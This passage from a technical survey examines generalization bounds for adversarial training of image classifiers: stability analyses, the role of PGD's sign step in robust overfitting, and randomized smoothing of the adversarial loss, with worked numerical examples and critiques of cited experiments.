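Substituting this into the formula for the squared distance gives at most (‖u − v‖ + αη)². Either way, a step on a shared example adds no more than αη to the distance. A step on the differing example adds no more than 2αL, as before. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives, for the averages,

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/n)(Δₜ + αη) + (1/n)(Δₜ + 2αL) ≤ Δₜ + α(η + 2L/n)

Adding up all the steps and multiplying by L produces the bound:

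generalization gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n)Σα

At ε = 0 this is the bound for smooth losses. For other values of ε, the η term can easily dominate. With L = 1, η = 0.1, n = 50,000 and Σα = 10, the η term contributes 1.0 and the n term 0.0004, so ten times as much data would reduce the total only from 1.0004 to 1.00004. With these values of L and η, the η term is larger for any dataset with more than 20 examples.

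With a fixed number of steps T and unlimited training data, SGD would almost never draw the differing example, so the two runs would almost always coincide and the gap would be close to zero. The recursion doesn't reflect this because it adds αη at every step, even while the distance is still zero. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore goes too far in taking the bound to suggest that robust test error rises with T even with infinitely many training examples. The η term is relevant to training that returns to the same examples many times, which is how people train robust networks.

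### Early stopping as a trade-off

Longer training loosens the bound on the generalization gap but reduces the optimisation error. For a fixed step size, Xiao and colleagues combine the two:

excess risk ≤ L(η + 2L/n)αT + D²/(αT) + L²α

Here D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. The first term rises with T and the second falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal. This happens at

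T* = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n))

and the bound there is 2D√(Lη + 2L²/n) + L²α.

With the same values as before, D = 1 and α = 0.0001, the best stopping time is about 31,600 steps and the bound is 0.63. With η = 0, it would be about 1.58 million steps, with a bound of 0.013. So in theory, training should stop much sooner when the loss has kinks. When the η term dominates, T* is proportional to 1/√ε, so quadrupling the perturbation radius halves it. Since nobody knows D, L or η for a real network, the stopping time has to be chosen using held-out data, as in the experiments of Rice and colleagues.

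The bound on the gap depends on the learning-rate schedule only through Σα, the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A cyclic schedule that rises steadily from zero to 2α and falls back to zero has the same sum as a constant α over the same number of steps, so in this theory any advantage of the cyclic schedule must come from needing fewer steps. Averaging the parameters over the run halves the bound.

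The growth of the η term also doesn't explain when robust overfitting begins. In their main runs, Xiao and colleagues use the same learning-rate schedule as Rice and colleagues, with tenfold cuts after epochs 100 and 150. About 95% of Σα accumulates in the first 100 epochs, so the bound barely rises after that, but robust test accuracy starts to fall at around epoch 100. This doesn't contradict the upper bound, since the gap may grow at any time while staying below it.

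### Which bound is tighter?

Both the general bound and the η-based one hold for a convex adversarial loss, so the smaller of the two is the better guarantee. For runs of at least one pass, and leaving out constant factors, the limits on the distance between runs compare as follows:

| Convex loss | Upper bound | Worst known example |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth (Hardt and colleagues) | LαT/n | LαT/n |
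| Any kinks (Bassily and colleagues) | Lα√T + LαT/n | Lα√T + LαT/n |
| η-approximately smooth (Xiao and colleagues) | ηαT + LαT/n | ηα√T + LαT/n |

The η-based upper bound is smaller than the general one only while η√T < L, or for fewer than (L/η)² steps. With L = 1 and η = 0.1, this is 100 steps. In the numerical example, Σα = 10 could come from two passes over the data (100,000 steps of size 0.0001). The general bound on the gap is then about 0.06, while the η-based bound is 1.0. For the η-based bound to be smaller after 100,000 steps, η would have to be below roughly 0.3% of L.

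Using the general bound instead of the η-based one also changes the recommended stopping time. In the example, it rises from 31,600 steps to about 215,000, and the excess-risk bound falls from 0.63 to 0.14. The new stopping time depends on ε only through any effect ε has on L and D. Robust overfitting occurs in long training runs, where the ε-dependent bound is usually not the tightest available, and this limits how much of the overfitting that bound can explain.

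The upper and lower bounds in the third row of the table also differ. Xiao and colleagues obtain the lower bound by scaling down the example of Bassily and colleagues so that its jumps have size η. This bound proves that some dependence on η is unavoidable for this class of functions, but after 10,000 steps it is 100 times smaller than the η term in the upper bound. Unlike Xing and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues don't derive their example from a smooth ordinary loss and an attack. Both lower bounds also concern the distance between parameters. Two models with very different parameters can still make similar predictions, so neither result proves that performance on new data suffers.

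### Experiments with different radii

Xiao and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (street photographs of house numbers). They trained an 18-layer residual network against ℓ∞ PGD with ε at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They fixed the learning rate at 0.01 to match the theorem.

Robust test accuracy fell faster during training when ε was larger. Late in training, the gap between training and test performance was much larger than the remaining training error, as the bound implies for large T. The decline was roughly proportional to T at ε = 2, but closer to √T at large ε. The researchers left this difference as an open question.

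The two upper bounds together offer a possible answer. Their minimum grows like ηT at first and like L√T once T exceeds (L/η)². The linear phase ends sooner when ε is larger. This matches the observed pattern only loosely, because the bounds apply to the value of a convex loss, while the experiments measured the accuracy of deep networks.

The experiments varied ε, which changes more than the size of the kinks. A larger ε also makes the classification task harder and can increase the size of the gradients. The kinks could have caused the faster decline, but so could other effects of ε. The study reports no error bars from repeated runs.

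### Without convexity

A smooth loss can still push the runs apart if it is non-convex. A step on a shared example can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + αβ, for instance when the runs are on opposite sides of a hilltop. Hardt and colleagues control this growth with step sizes that shrink like 1/t. They also use the fact that SGD typically takes many steps before it first draws the differing example, and by then the step size is small.

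Xiao and colleagues extend this argument to the adversarial loss. If its values lie between 0 and B and the step sizes are at most 1/(βt), then

generalization gap ≤ [BL_θ + (2L² + Lηn)T] / (β(n − 1))

For large n, the η term approaches LηT/β, so again more data doesn't remove it. The opposite extreme is a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards at least as steeply as a bowl with some curvature m > 0. That curvature pulls the runs back together at every step, so the gap is at most Lη/m + 2L²/(mn). Kinks can still make this bound worse, but it doesn't grow with training time.

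Smoothing the loss wouldn't guarantee stability for a deep network. *Stability of SGD* (2021) proves a lower bound for non-convex smooth losses with a constant step size and concludes that smoothness alone can't avoid a pessimistic result. Analysing deep learning this way would need other conditions on the loss. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) also points out that computing uniform stability for a deep network is usually intractable, so bounds based on it rely on assumed properties of the loss and the algorithm.

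### Data, networks of agents and random perturbations

Uniform stability considers the worst possible pair of datasets. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, instead average over datasets drawn from the actual distribution. For a single pass over the data with a convex adversarial loss and a fixed step size, their bound on the gap is of order

LηαT + [σLαT + L√(Lη) αT + L√(ραT)]/n

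where σ measures how much gradients vary between examples, and ρ is the excess risk of the starting parameters. Consistent data and a good starting point therefore improve the guarantee. But they affect only the terms divided by n, which contributed 0.0004 in the numerical example. The term LηαT is the same as before.

The dependence on data helps explain a side effect of data poisoning, the altering of training images to sabotage a model. Adversarial training on some poisoned datasets produces models that perform badly on normal images but have a smaller generalization gap. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to a lower adversarial risk on the poisoned distribution. A model can therefore have a small gap and still perform poorly if its training data differ from the data it will be used on.

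In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025), the training data are spread over K agents, computers that each hold N examples and regularly average their parameters with their neighbours'. For convex losses the gap is at most

2LαT(L_zε + L/(KN))

Adding agents or data reduces only the second term. The researchers simulated ten agents with ten examples each, using logistic regression under ℓ2 attacks, and the gap grew with both ε and T. Agents that were all connected to one another had smaller gaps than isolated ones, which the bound doesn't capture.

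That simulation confirms the predicted trends but weakens the case that kinks cause them. Kanai and colleagues' analysis implies that under ℓ2 attacks, the adversarial logistic loss of a linear classifier has a kink only at θ = 0. Away from that point, something else must have made the gap grow with ε. One possible reason is that a stronger attack can produce larger gradients and so increase L, which appears even in the bound for smooth losses.

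*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial training with methods that aim for probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction remains correct under random perturbations. Most of these methods replace the maximum over perturbations with an average or another statistic of the loss. Across 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures, adversarial training generally had the larger generalization error, but it also protected better against both worst-case and random perturbations.

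Zhang and colleagues use approximate smoothness to analyse both families of methods. But in their theorem for adversarial training, the constant corresponding to η doesn't vanish when the perturbation radius is zero, so it can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the ordinary loss. The comparison between methods also mixes two effects, because replacing a maximum with an average removes many kinks and weakens the training perturbations.

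### Why the bounds don't establish a cause

If an upper bound and the measured gap both grow with ε and T, kinks may be causing the gap, but any other mechanism that grows with ε and T would explain it equally well. The lower bounds show that kinks can cause instability in specially constructed problems. Neither result shows how much a trained network's gap would shrink if its loss were smooth.

There is at least one mechanism that needs no kinks. *Does Order Matter* (2026) proves that overfitting on unaltered data can create a robust generalization gap by itself. Suppose the labels in a regression problem contain random noise with variance s². On new data, no model can have an expected squared loss below s², and an attack can only raise the loss. A model that memorises some of the noise can have a training loss of s² − c, for some c > 0. If its output changes by at most M times the change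 in the input, an attack of radius ε raises the training loss to at most (√(s² − c) + Mε)². This is still below s² whenever

Mε < s − √(s² − c)

so the adversarial loss is higher on new data than on the training data. The argument never uses the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, and it applies equally to a loss with no kinks. Another rival explanation concerns the sign step in PGD, which can turn a tiny difference between two gradients into a full-sized difference between two attacks.

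## Is the attack's sign step to blame for robust overfitting?

Adversarial training uses the input that PGD finds, which may not be the exact worst one. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to PGD's sign function, which moves every pixel by a full step however small its gradient is.

### How far the attacked input moves

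Write z_adv(θ) for the input that an attack returns when the model has parameters θ. The attack's expansiveness q is the largest value of

‖z_adv(θ₁) − z_adv(θ₂)‖ / ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

over all examples and all pairs of parameters more than some small distance c apart. With c = 0, this is the constant C that Kanai and colleagues use for the exact worst input. A positive c keeps q finite even for attacks that jump. If an image has d pixel values, two attacked versions of it differ by at most 2ε√d in Euclidean distance, so q is at most 2ε√d/c.

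Expansiveness matters because each training run attacks its own model. Take two runs whose datasets differ in one example, and suppose that the ordinary loss is convex and smooth in θ. If both runs trained on the same attacked input, a step on a shared example wouldn't push them apart. But their attacked inputs can differ by qΔ when their parameters differ by Δ, and this changes the gradient by up to L_z·qΔ. The average distance therefore satisfies

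Δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + αL_z q)Δₜ + 2αL/n

While the two runs coincide, the attack adds nothing to the distance between them, and for a fixed q the whole bound shrinks like 1/n. The η-based bound of Xiao and colleagues has neither property. However, the new bound allows the distance to grow exponentially. With L = L_z = 1, α = 0.0001, n = 50,000 and 100,000 steps, it limits the distance to about 0.9 for q = 1 and 9,700 for q = 2. The second value is useless because two runs can't be more than 20 apart after that many steps of this size.

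The growth factor is even larger for non-convex losses. For strongly convex losses with curvature m, the distance stays below 4L/(n(m − 2qL_z)) no matter how long training lasts, provided q is less than m/(2L_z).

An attack step adds s·G(gradient) to the input, where s is the step size and G is the sign function in standard PGD. The proof bounds q using the product of s and the Lipschitz constant of G, but the sign function has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, if a change in θ turns a pixel's gradient from 0.000001 to −0.000001, the pixel moves down by s instead of up. With s = 2 on the 0–255 scale, the two results differ by 4.

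### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

To test this explanation, Tian and Mao replaced sign(x) with tanh(kx), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and has slope k at zero. As k increases, the function gets closer to sign(x). They trained models on CIFAR-10 with k between 1 and 100,000, and ran similar experiments on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Each run lasted 200 epochs with ε = 8/255. The attacks took ten steps, of size 2/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 1/255 on SVHN.

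The gap between a model's training and test error narrowed as k decreased, whether measured without an attack, under the tanh attack used in training, or under ordinary sign-PGD. The trends were similar on all three datasets.

The contrast is clearest in the CIFAR-10 training curves, where robust overfitting set in as usual after the first learning rate cut with k = 100,000, but test error didn't rise with k = 10. Each curve shows error under the tanh attack that the model trained against. The gap between training and test error also stayed small throughout training when the attack followed the raw gradient, without sign or tanh.

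### A small gap can hide a high robust error

The models trained with smoother attacks remained vulnerable to sign-PGD, even on their own training images. At small k, their training error was far higher under sign-PGD than under the tanh attack, and the two errors converged only as k grew. The model trained on raw-gradient attacks also had consistently high errors under sign-PGD on both training and test images.

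Test error is training error plus the gap between the two, so robust test error can be higher even when the gap is smaller. Tian and Mao acknowledge that error can remain high despite a small gap because the training attack differs from sign-PGD. Their experiment is evidence about what causes the gap, but it isn't a better way to train robust models.

Error on unaltered test images also fell as k decreased. Tian and Mao suggest that the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy might be a side effect of the sign step. But a weaker training attack would also lower error on unaltered images, since adversarial training with no attack is ordinary training.

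### Other steepest-ascent steps

The sign step is the move that most increases a linear approximation of the loss when the move's size is limited in the ∞-norm. Limiting the size in a different p-norm gives a different step. For p = 2, the step is the gradient rescaled to a fixed length, and for p = 1, it changes only the pixel value with the steepest gradient. Tian and Mao trained models with steps for various values of p, keeping the total perturbation within the same ℓ∞ limit of ε. They adjusted the step sizes so that the sets of allowed moves had equal volume.

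Larger values of p tended to produce larger gaps. For nearly all p from 1.3 upwards, the gap on CIFAR-10 exceeded 30 percentage points. Continued training raised the test error for p = 2 and p = 6, but not for p = 1. Sign-PGD was again the strongest attack.

Tian and Mao attribute the trend to expansiveness. They prove that if every coordinate of the gradient has size at least r, the Lipschitz constant of the step function is at least 1/(r·d^(1/p)). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this lower bound is 3,072 times higher for p = ∞ than for p = 1. But expansiveness depends on the Lipschitz constant multiplied by the step size, and the equal-volume rule makes the step about 1,130 times longer for p = 1. The lower bound on this product is therefore only about 2.7 times higher for p = ∞. The true constants may differ by more, but the theorem accounts for little of the contrast.

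A simpler explanation is that the p = 1 attack is weak. Each step changes one pixel value, so ten steps from the original image change at most ten of its 3,072 values, although the ℓ∞ limit allows changes to all of them.

### Expansiveness or attack strength?

The tanh experiment has the same weakness. When kx is small, tanh(kx) is close to kx, so the attack behaves like one that follows the raw gradient with step size sk. At k = 10, that step size is about 0.08 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A pixel can then reach the edge of its allowed range in ten steps only if its gradient is at least about 0.04.

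Raw gradients with respect to the image are usually small. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, searched step sizes from 1 to 30,000 to make raw-gradient attacks effective. The attack at k = 10 may therefore barely have changed the images, while at k = 100,000 the corresponding step size is about 780, well within that range. This comparison is rough because the scale of the gradients depends on the model and the code.

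Training against weak attacks avoids robust overfitting even when the attack uses the sign function. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD and values of ε from 0 to 10 on the 0–255 scale. They saw no robust overfitting at small ε and strong overfitting at large ε. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is less pronounced at ε = 2 than at larger radii.

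Yu and colleagues then fixed ε at 8 and removed some of the attacked examples from training. Removing those with small losses eliminated robust overfitting, but removing those with large losses didn't. The attack still used the sign function, so the sign step alone isn't enough to cause robust overfitting. It may still contribute, because classifiers tend to have small input gradients on examples they fit well, and the sign function amplifies small gradients the most.

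Robust overfitting can also occur without the sign function. Rice and colleagues found it under ℓ2 attacks, which normally follow the rescaled gradient instead of its signs. Robust test error rose from 28.4% at the best checkpoint to 31.1% at the end of training on CIFAR-10, and from 63.0% to 94.8% on ImageNet. This contradicts an explanation based only on the sign function, but not the broader one based on expansiveness, because the rescaled gradient can also change abruptly when the gradient is close to zero.

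An attack can be strong without the sign step. The simplest raw-gradient version of PGD clips the perturbation after every step, which discards much of the information about gradient size. Yang and colleagues instead keep the accumulated perturbation unclipped, and clip it only to compute the next gradient and to produce the final image. Seven steps of this attack reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 42.9%, compared with 43.2% for sign-PGD and 44.5% for the simple raw-gradient version.

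Networks trained with the improved attack also resisted sign-PGD. With ten attack steps in training, a wide residual network classified 52.2% of test images correctly under sign-PGD, compared with 48.3% for the same network trained with sign-PGD. The figures were 47.2% and 38.2% for a smaller residual network. Dropping the sign therefore doesn't necessarily cause the vulnerability in Tian and Mao's experiments. The improved attack still didn't beat early stopping, since Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint reached 56.8%, although they used a different network.

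### Kinks in the loss or jumps in the attack

The two accounts describe the same mechanism up to a point. For a convex ordinary loss, a step on a shared example increases the distance between two runs by at most

αL_z · min(qΔ, 2ε√d)

The first term in the minimum leads to Tian and Mao's bound. The second gives the term αη from Xiao and colleagues' analysis, with distances between inputs measured in the Euclidean norm. For an attack that jumps, the second term is soon smaller. Tian and Mao's proof requires c to be at most the smallest nonzero distance between the runs. In the earlier numerical example, the first separation is at most 0.0002, so c is also at most 0.0002. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the general limit on q, 2ε√d/c, is then at least 17,000.

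In a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks, the attack jumps exactly where the adversarial loss has kinks. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) shows that one sign step of size ε finds the exact worst input, so a smoother attack would remove the jumps only by failing to find that input.

But an attack's output can jump even where h has no kink. For example, with the loss −(x′ − θ)², an original input of 0 and ε = 8, the worst input for any θ between −8 and 8 is θ itself, so h is flat at zero over that range. Suppose PGD starts from 0 and takes seven sign steps of size 2. At θ = 0.01 it alternates between 2 and 0 and stops at 2, and at θ = −0.01 it stops at −2. As θ goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the worst input moves by 0.02 but the attacked input moves by 4. The parameter gradient used in training jumps from about −4 to 4, although the gradient of h is zero at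 both values of θ. Replacing sign(x) with tanh(0.1x) makes the steps shrink near the loss's peak, and the two attacked inputs end up only about 0.02 apart.

The accounts therefore predict different effects from changing the attack. If kinks in h cause the gap, two attacks that both come close to the exact maximum should produce similar gaps. If expansiveness causes it, the attack whose perturbations change less when θ changes should produce the smaller gap. The η-based bound can't distinguish between these attacks because, as Tian and Mao point out, every attack confined to the same set of perturbations has the same bound η = 2L_zε, including one that leaves the input unchanged.

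An earlier experiment is a problem for both accounts. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, saved checkpoints during adversarial training and used each one to attack the training and test images. They then trained a new network from scratch on each set of attacked images, with the ordinary loss and no further attacks. On CIFAR-10, the new networks' test error rose from 3.6% for checkpoint 80 to 23.9% for checkpoint 120, around when robust overfitting began. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49%.

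The new networks trained on fixed images, so neither the kinks created by taking a maximum nor a changing attack could affect their training. The attacked images had become harder to learn from. Attacks that started from different random points near the same image also ended further apart as adversarial training went on, even though the average perturbation became smaller. The attack used the sign function throughout, so the change must have come from the model. Tian and Mao conjecture that the model's decision boundary becomes more complex as it memorises attacked examples. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* likewise attributes robust overfitting to memorised noise, which leaves test images correctly classified but easier to attack.

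Tian and Mao's theory also can't establish the cause, because they prove only upper bounds. They state this as their main limitation, while maintaining that their experiments support the explanation. For error measured under sign-PGD, their bound approaches a constant as n grows:

(1 − δ/B) · L_x · 2ε√d

Here δ is the average distance between the two runs in the worst case, B is the largest possible distance, and L_x limits how quickly the loss changes with the input. This expression is largest when δ = 0, even though the runs then end at identical parameters and the gap must be zero, so the constant comes from the method of proof. Tian and Mao see the constant as a sign of an intrinsic difficulty, but accept that the true gap may still vanish.

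A decisive experiment would compare attacks that are equally strong but differ in expansiveness. Tian and Mao varied k, which changes both strength and expansiveness. Yang and colleagues' attack is a natural candidate, but they report only test accuracy for the networks trained with it, so we can't tell whether the gap shrank. A new experiment would need to track training and test error under the same strong attack over a long run, and measure how far each training attack's output moves when θ changes slightly. A smaller gap for the less expansive attack would support Tian and Mao, while equal gaps would leave kinks in h as a possible cause. Such a pair may be hard to find, because a strong attack has to turn small gradients into large changes to the image, which also tends to make it expansive.

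## What does averaging the loss over random parameter noise gain and cost?

Tian and Mao's tanh attack avoids abrupt jumps, but it is also a weaker attack. Randomized smoothing keeps the attack at full strength and instead averages the adversarial loss over small random changes to the model's parameters:

h_γ(θ) = E h(θ + γu)

Here u is a random vector of length at most 1, and the smoothing radius γ sets the size of the noise. The University of Waterloo's *Randomized smoothing* lecture notes introduce this kind of average as a convolution. A separate technique, also called randomized smoothing, averages a classifier's outputs over noisy inputs.

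### How averaging rounds off a kink

With one parameter, h_γ(θ) is the average height of h between θ − γ and θ + γ. Moving θ slightly to the right adds a sliver at the right end of this interval and drops one at the left end, so the slope is

h_γ′(θ) = [h(θ + γ) − h(θ − γ)] / (2γ)

The adversarial loss is continuous, so the slope of h_γ can't jump, even where the slope of h does. If the slope of h jumps by J at a kink, the slope of h_γ changes by about the same amount over a distance of 2γ. The curvature of h_γ there is about J/(2γ), which is large when γ is small but always finite.

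Averaging turns the V-shaped loss |θ| into θ²/(2γ) + γ/2 between −γ and γ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. On the original loss, gradient descent with α = 0.1 bounced between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. With γ = 0.1, the slope at 0.05 is 0.5 instead of 1, so the next step lands on the minimum. But if α is larger than 2γ, the rounded bottom curves too sharply for the step size, and the bouncing continues.

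The V is symmetric, so smoothing doesn't move its minimum. The earlier worked example, h(θ) = (|θ − 1| + 0.5|θ|)², is not symmetric about its minimum at θ = 1, where the slope jumps from −0.5 to 1.5. Its smoothed minimum is where these two slopes cancel on average. To leading order, the noise must land to the right of the kink a quarter of the time, which moves the minimum to θ = 1 − γ/2. For this loss, that location is exact for any γ up to 2/3.

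| | Small-γ formula | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the loss at θ = 1 | γ/2 | 0.054 | 0.0050 |
| Minimiser of h_γ | 1 − γ/2 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Excess of h at that minimiser | γ/4 | 0.026 | 0.0025 |
| Curvature of h_γ at that minimiser | 1/γ | 11.5 | 101.5 |
| Standard deviation of one sampled gradient there | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| The same for an average of 16 samples | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

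Reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the approximation bias about ten times smaller, but also lowers the largest stable step size near the minimum from about 0.17 to 0.02. The sampling noise barely changes.

### Sampling noise and extra attacks

Nobody can compute the average over u exactly for a real network, so training draws a random u, attacks the model with parameters θ + γu, and uses the parameter gradient at the attacked input. This gradient exists with probability 1, and its average over u is the gradient of h_γ.

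In the worked example, a sampled gradient at the smoothed minimiser is about 1.5 a quarter of the time and about −0.5 otherwise. Its variance is 0.25 × 1.5² + 0.75 × 0.5² = 0.75, which gives the standard deviation of 0.87. A step of size α therefore moves θ by −1.5α or +0.5α, the same moves that made gradient descent jump back and forth across the original kink. With one sample per update, each step is no smoother than before, and the smoothing appears only in the average over many steps.

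Averaging Q samples divides the standard deviation by √Q, so 16 samples reduce it to a quarter. But each sample needs its own attack, because the worst input depends on the parameters. With seven-step PGD, an update with 16 samples takes 128 gradient computations per training example instead of eight.

Batch training can average out the parameter noise without extra attacks if each example in the batch gets its own random u. However, each example then needs its own perturbed copy of the network, which makes it harder to process the batch efficiently.

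### Bounds for models with many parameters

In *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011), Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright give bounds for any convex L-Lipschitz loss with d parameters. For noise drawn from a ball of radius γ,

h(θ) ≤ h_γ(θ) ≤ h(θ) + Lγ

‖∇h_γ(θ₁) − ∇h_γ(θ₂)‖ ≤ (L√d/γ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

and the variance of one sampled gradient is at most L². The smoothed loss can't be below the original because a convex function's average over symmetric noise is at least its value at the centre. It can't be more than Lγ above because the noise moves the parameters by at most γ. For a non-convex loss, h_γ may be higher or lower than h, but the two still differ by at most Lγ, and the second bound holds up to a constant factor.

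The second bound comes from the fact that ∇h_γ(θ) is the average of ∇h over a ball around θ. The balls around two nearby points overlap, and the shared region contributes equally to both averages. The averages can differ only because of the parts that don't overlap, whose share of the volume grows with the distance between the centres.

The factor √d arises because high-dimensional balls overlap little unless their centres are close together. A random point in a ball of radius γ is typically only about γ/√d from the centre along any given direction. Most of the ball's volume therefore lies in a slab about γ/√d thick, and moving the ball that far along the same direction changes the average substantially. The noise has a length close to γ, but only a small part of it points across any particular kink.

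Two example losses show how this affects the choice of γ. The first, |θ₁|, depends on only one of the d parameters and has a crease at θ₁ = 0. In high dimensions, smoothing raises the loss at the crease by about 0.8γ/√d and gives it a curvature of about 0.8√d/γ. The second, ‖θ‖, is a cone, and noise in any direction from its tip increases the loss. Smoothing raises the loss at the tip by almost γ but gives it a curvature of only about 1/γ.

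For a loss with only a crease or only a cone, some radius could avoid the dimension penalty. Duchi and colleagues combine both shapes in one loss, so a single radius has to work for both. They prove that the largest bias times the gradient's Lipschitz constant is then at least a constant times L²√d. The factor √d is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, but a larger radius could be acceptable for a loss whose kinks are mostly isolated creases.

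Gaussian noise doesn't escape this limit:

| Noise | Bound on the bias | Bound on the gradient's Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a ball of radius γ | Lγ | L√d/γ |
| Gaussian with standard deviation γ per parameter | Lγ√d | L/γ |
| Uniform on a cube, each parameter within γ | Lγ√d | 2L√d/γ |

A Gaussian vector with standard deviation γ per parameter has length about γ√d, so the factor √d appears in the bias instead of the gradient bound. Replacing γ with γ/√d in the second row gives the first row. Noise drawn from a cube has weaker guarantees but is easier to generate when each update needs only a few coordinates.

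### Choosing the smoothing radius

Suppose the loss is convex and training should end within τ of the minimum. Allowing half of this error for bias gives γ = τ/(2L), so the gradient's Lipschitz constant is β = 2L²√d/τ. If D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, gradient descent on the smoothed loss needs at most about βD²/τ = 2L²D²√d/τ² steps. Subgradient descent on the original loss achieves the same accuracy in L²D²/τ² steps if the parameters it visits are averaged. By these bounds, smoothing makes plain gradient descent slower.

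The benefit comes from accelerated methods, which combine the current gradient with information from earlier ones. On a smooth convex loss, their error falls like βD²/T² instead of βD²/T. If the sampling noise is negligible, the fixed-radius theorem of Duchi and colleagues bounds the error by

4L√d D²/(T²γ) + Lγ

The bound is smallest when its two terms are equal, at γ = 2Dd^(1/4)/T, where it is 4LDd^(1/4)/T. Reaching accuracy τ then takes 4LDd^(1/4)/τ updates, so the number of updates grows as 1/τ instead of 1/τ².

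For a model with 10 million parameters, L = D = 1 and τ = 0.01, the best radius is 0.005 and the accelerated method needs about 22,500 updates, while subgradient descent on the kinked loss needs 10,000. Smoothing has the better guarantee only when τ is below LD/(4d^(1/4)), which is about 0.0044 here. Real training may need fewer updates than either bound, but the comparison shows how a large d can cancel the advantage of a smooth loss.

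Sampling noise adds another term. The main convergence result shrinks the radius during training, roughly as 2Dd^(1/4)/t at step t, so the bias disappears over time. With Q samples per update, the expected error is at most

10LDd^(1/4)/T + 5LD/√(TQ)

The second term covers both the parameter noise and the random choice of training examples. Extra samples reduce only this term, so they stop helping much once Q is about T/√d.

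The product TQ is the total number of sampled gradients, and each requires an attack. For a fixed total, using more samples per update leaves the second term unchanged and increases the first, because there are fewer updates. The bound can't be improved much, because for the worst convex Lipschitz losses, no method can guarantee an error below the order of LD/√N after N sampled gradients. Smoothing can therefore reduce the number of updates, which helps if many attacks can run in parallel, but it can't improve how the total number of attacks grows with the required accuracy.

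### Evidence from convex experiments

Duchi and colleagues tested the prediction on linear regression with an absolute-value loss, using 1,000 data points. They counted the updates needed to reach a fixed accuracy and averaged over 20 runs. With 1,600 parameters, the results were:

| Samples per update | Updates | Total gradient samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,610 | 1,610 |
| 5 | 449 | about 2,200 |
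| 20 | 252 | about 5,000 |
| 100 | 191 | about 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 169 | about 169,000 |

The first few extra samples per update saved many updates, but going from 100 to 1,000 saved only 11%. The total number of gradient samples rose throughout. With 50 parameters, however, going from one to five samples per update cut the number of updates from 612 to 117, so the total stayed about the same. It rose beyond five samples per update.

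In a second experiment, on learning a distance measure between data points, extra samples reduced computing time as well as the number of updates. Each update included a slow matrix calculation, so it made sense to average many quickly computed gradients first. Going from 64 samples to 128 brought no further improvement. In adversarial training, by contrast, the parameter update is quick and the attack that produces each gradient is slow.

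A third experiment tested whether smoothing was necessary by comparing the accelerated, smoothed method with a simpler method that took all its samples at the current parameters. The two performed equally well with one sample per update, but as the number of samples grew, the smoothed method needed far fewer updates than the simpler one. The simpler method also had no acceleration, so the result supports the combination of smoothing and acceleration rather than smoothing alone. The researchers say they don't know in general whether smoothing is necessary for these rates.

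### Stationary points of non-convex losses

The adversarial loss of a deep network isn't convex, so no efficient method is guaranteed to find its minimum. For smooth losses, the usual goal is a point where the gradient is almost zero, but that is too demanding for a loss with kinks. On a V-shaped loss, for example, an algorithm would have to hit the minimum exactly.

Even getting close to such a point can take a number of steps exponential in d, as Kornowski and Shamir (2021) prove in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*. In their construction, a narrow channel leads in a random direction to the flat region that contains all the stationary points. Elsewhere the loss gives no information about the channel's location, so an algorithm is very unlikely to find it.

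Goldstein stationarity is a weaker goal that an algorithm can achieve. A point θ is (γ, ν)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients of h at points within γ of θ, including generalised gradients at kinks, has length at most ν. In the worked example, θ = 0.95 meets this condition for γ = 0.1 and any ν. The slope of h there is −0.525, but h has positive slopes at points beyond the kink that are less than 0.1 away, so some weighted average of the slopes is zero.

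Lin, Zheng and Jordan (2022), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that the gradient of h_γ is always one of these averages, so h is (γ, ν)-Goldstein stationary wherever the gradient of h_γ has norm at most ν. Training on h_γ therefore gives a guarantee about h itself, even when h is not convex. If h is β-smooth, its gradient at such a point has norm at most ν + βγ. The guarantee is harder to interpret when h has kinks, and Kornowski and Shamir point out that some Goldstein stationary points don't look like stationary points in any intuitive sense.

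The method that Lin and colleagues propose uses only values of the loss. It picks a random direction w of length 1 and estimates the smoothed gradient as

(d/2γ)[h(θ + γw) − h(θ − γw)]w

With one parameter, this is exactly the slope formula for h_γ. With many parameters, each estimate measures the change in only one direction, so it is noisy. The table shows how many queries each approach needs to reach a (γ, ν)-Goldstein stationary point, omitting constants and the dependence on L and the starting loss.

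| Information from each query | Order of the number of queries |
|---|---|
| Loss values, method of Lin and colleagues | d^(3/2)/(γν⁴) |
| Loss values, later method | d/(γν³) |
| Gradients, randomised methods | 1/(γν³) |

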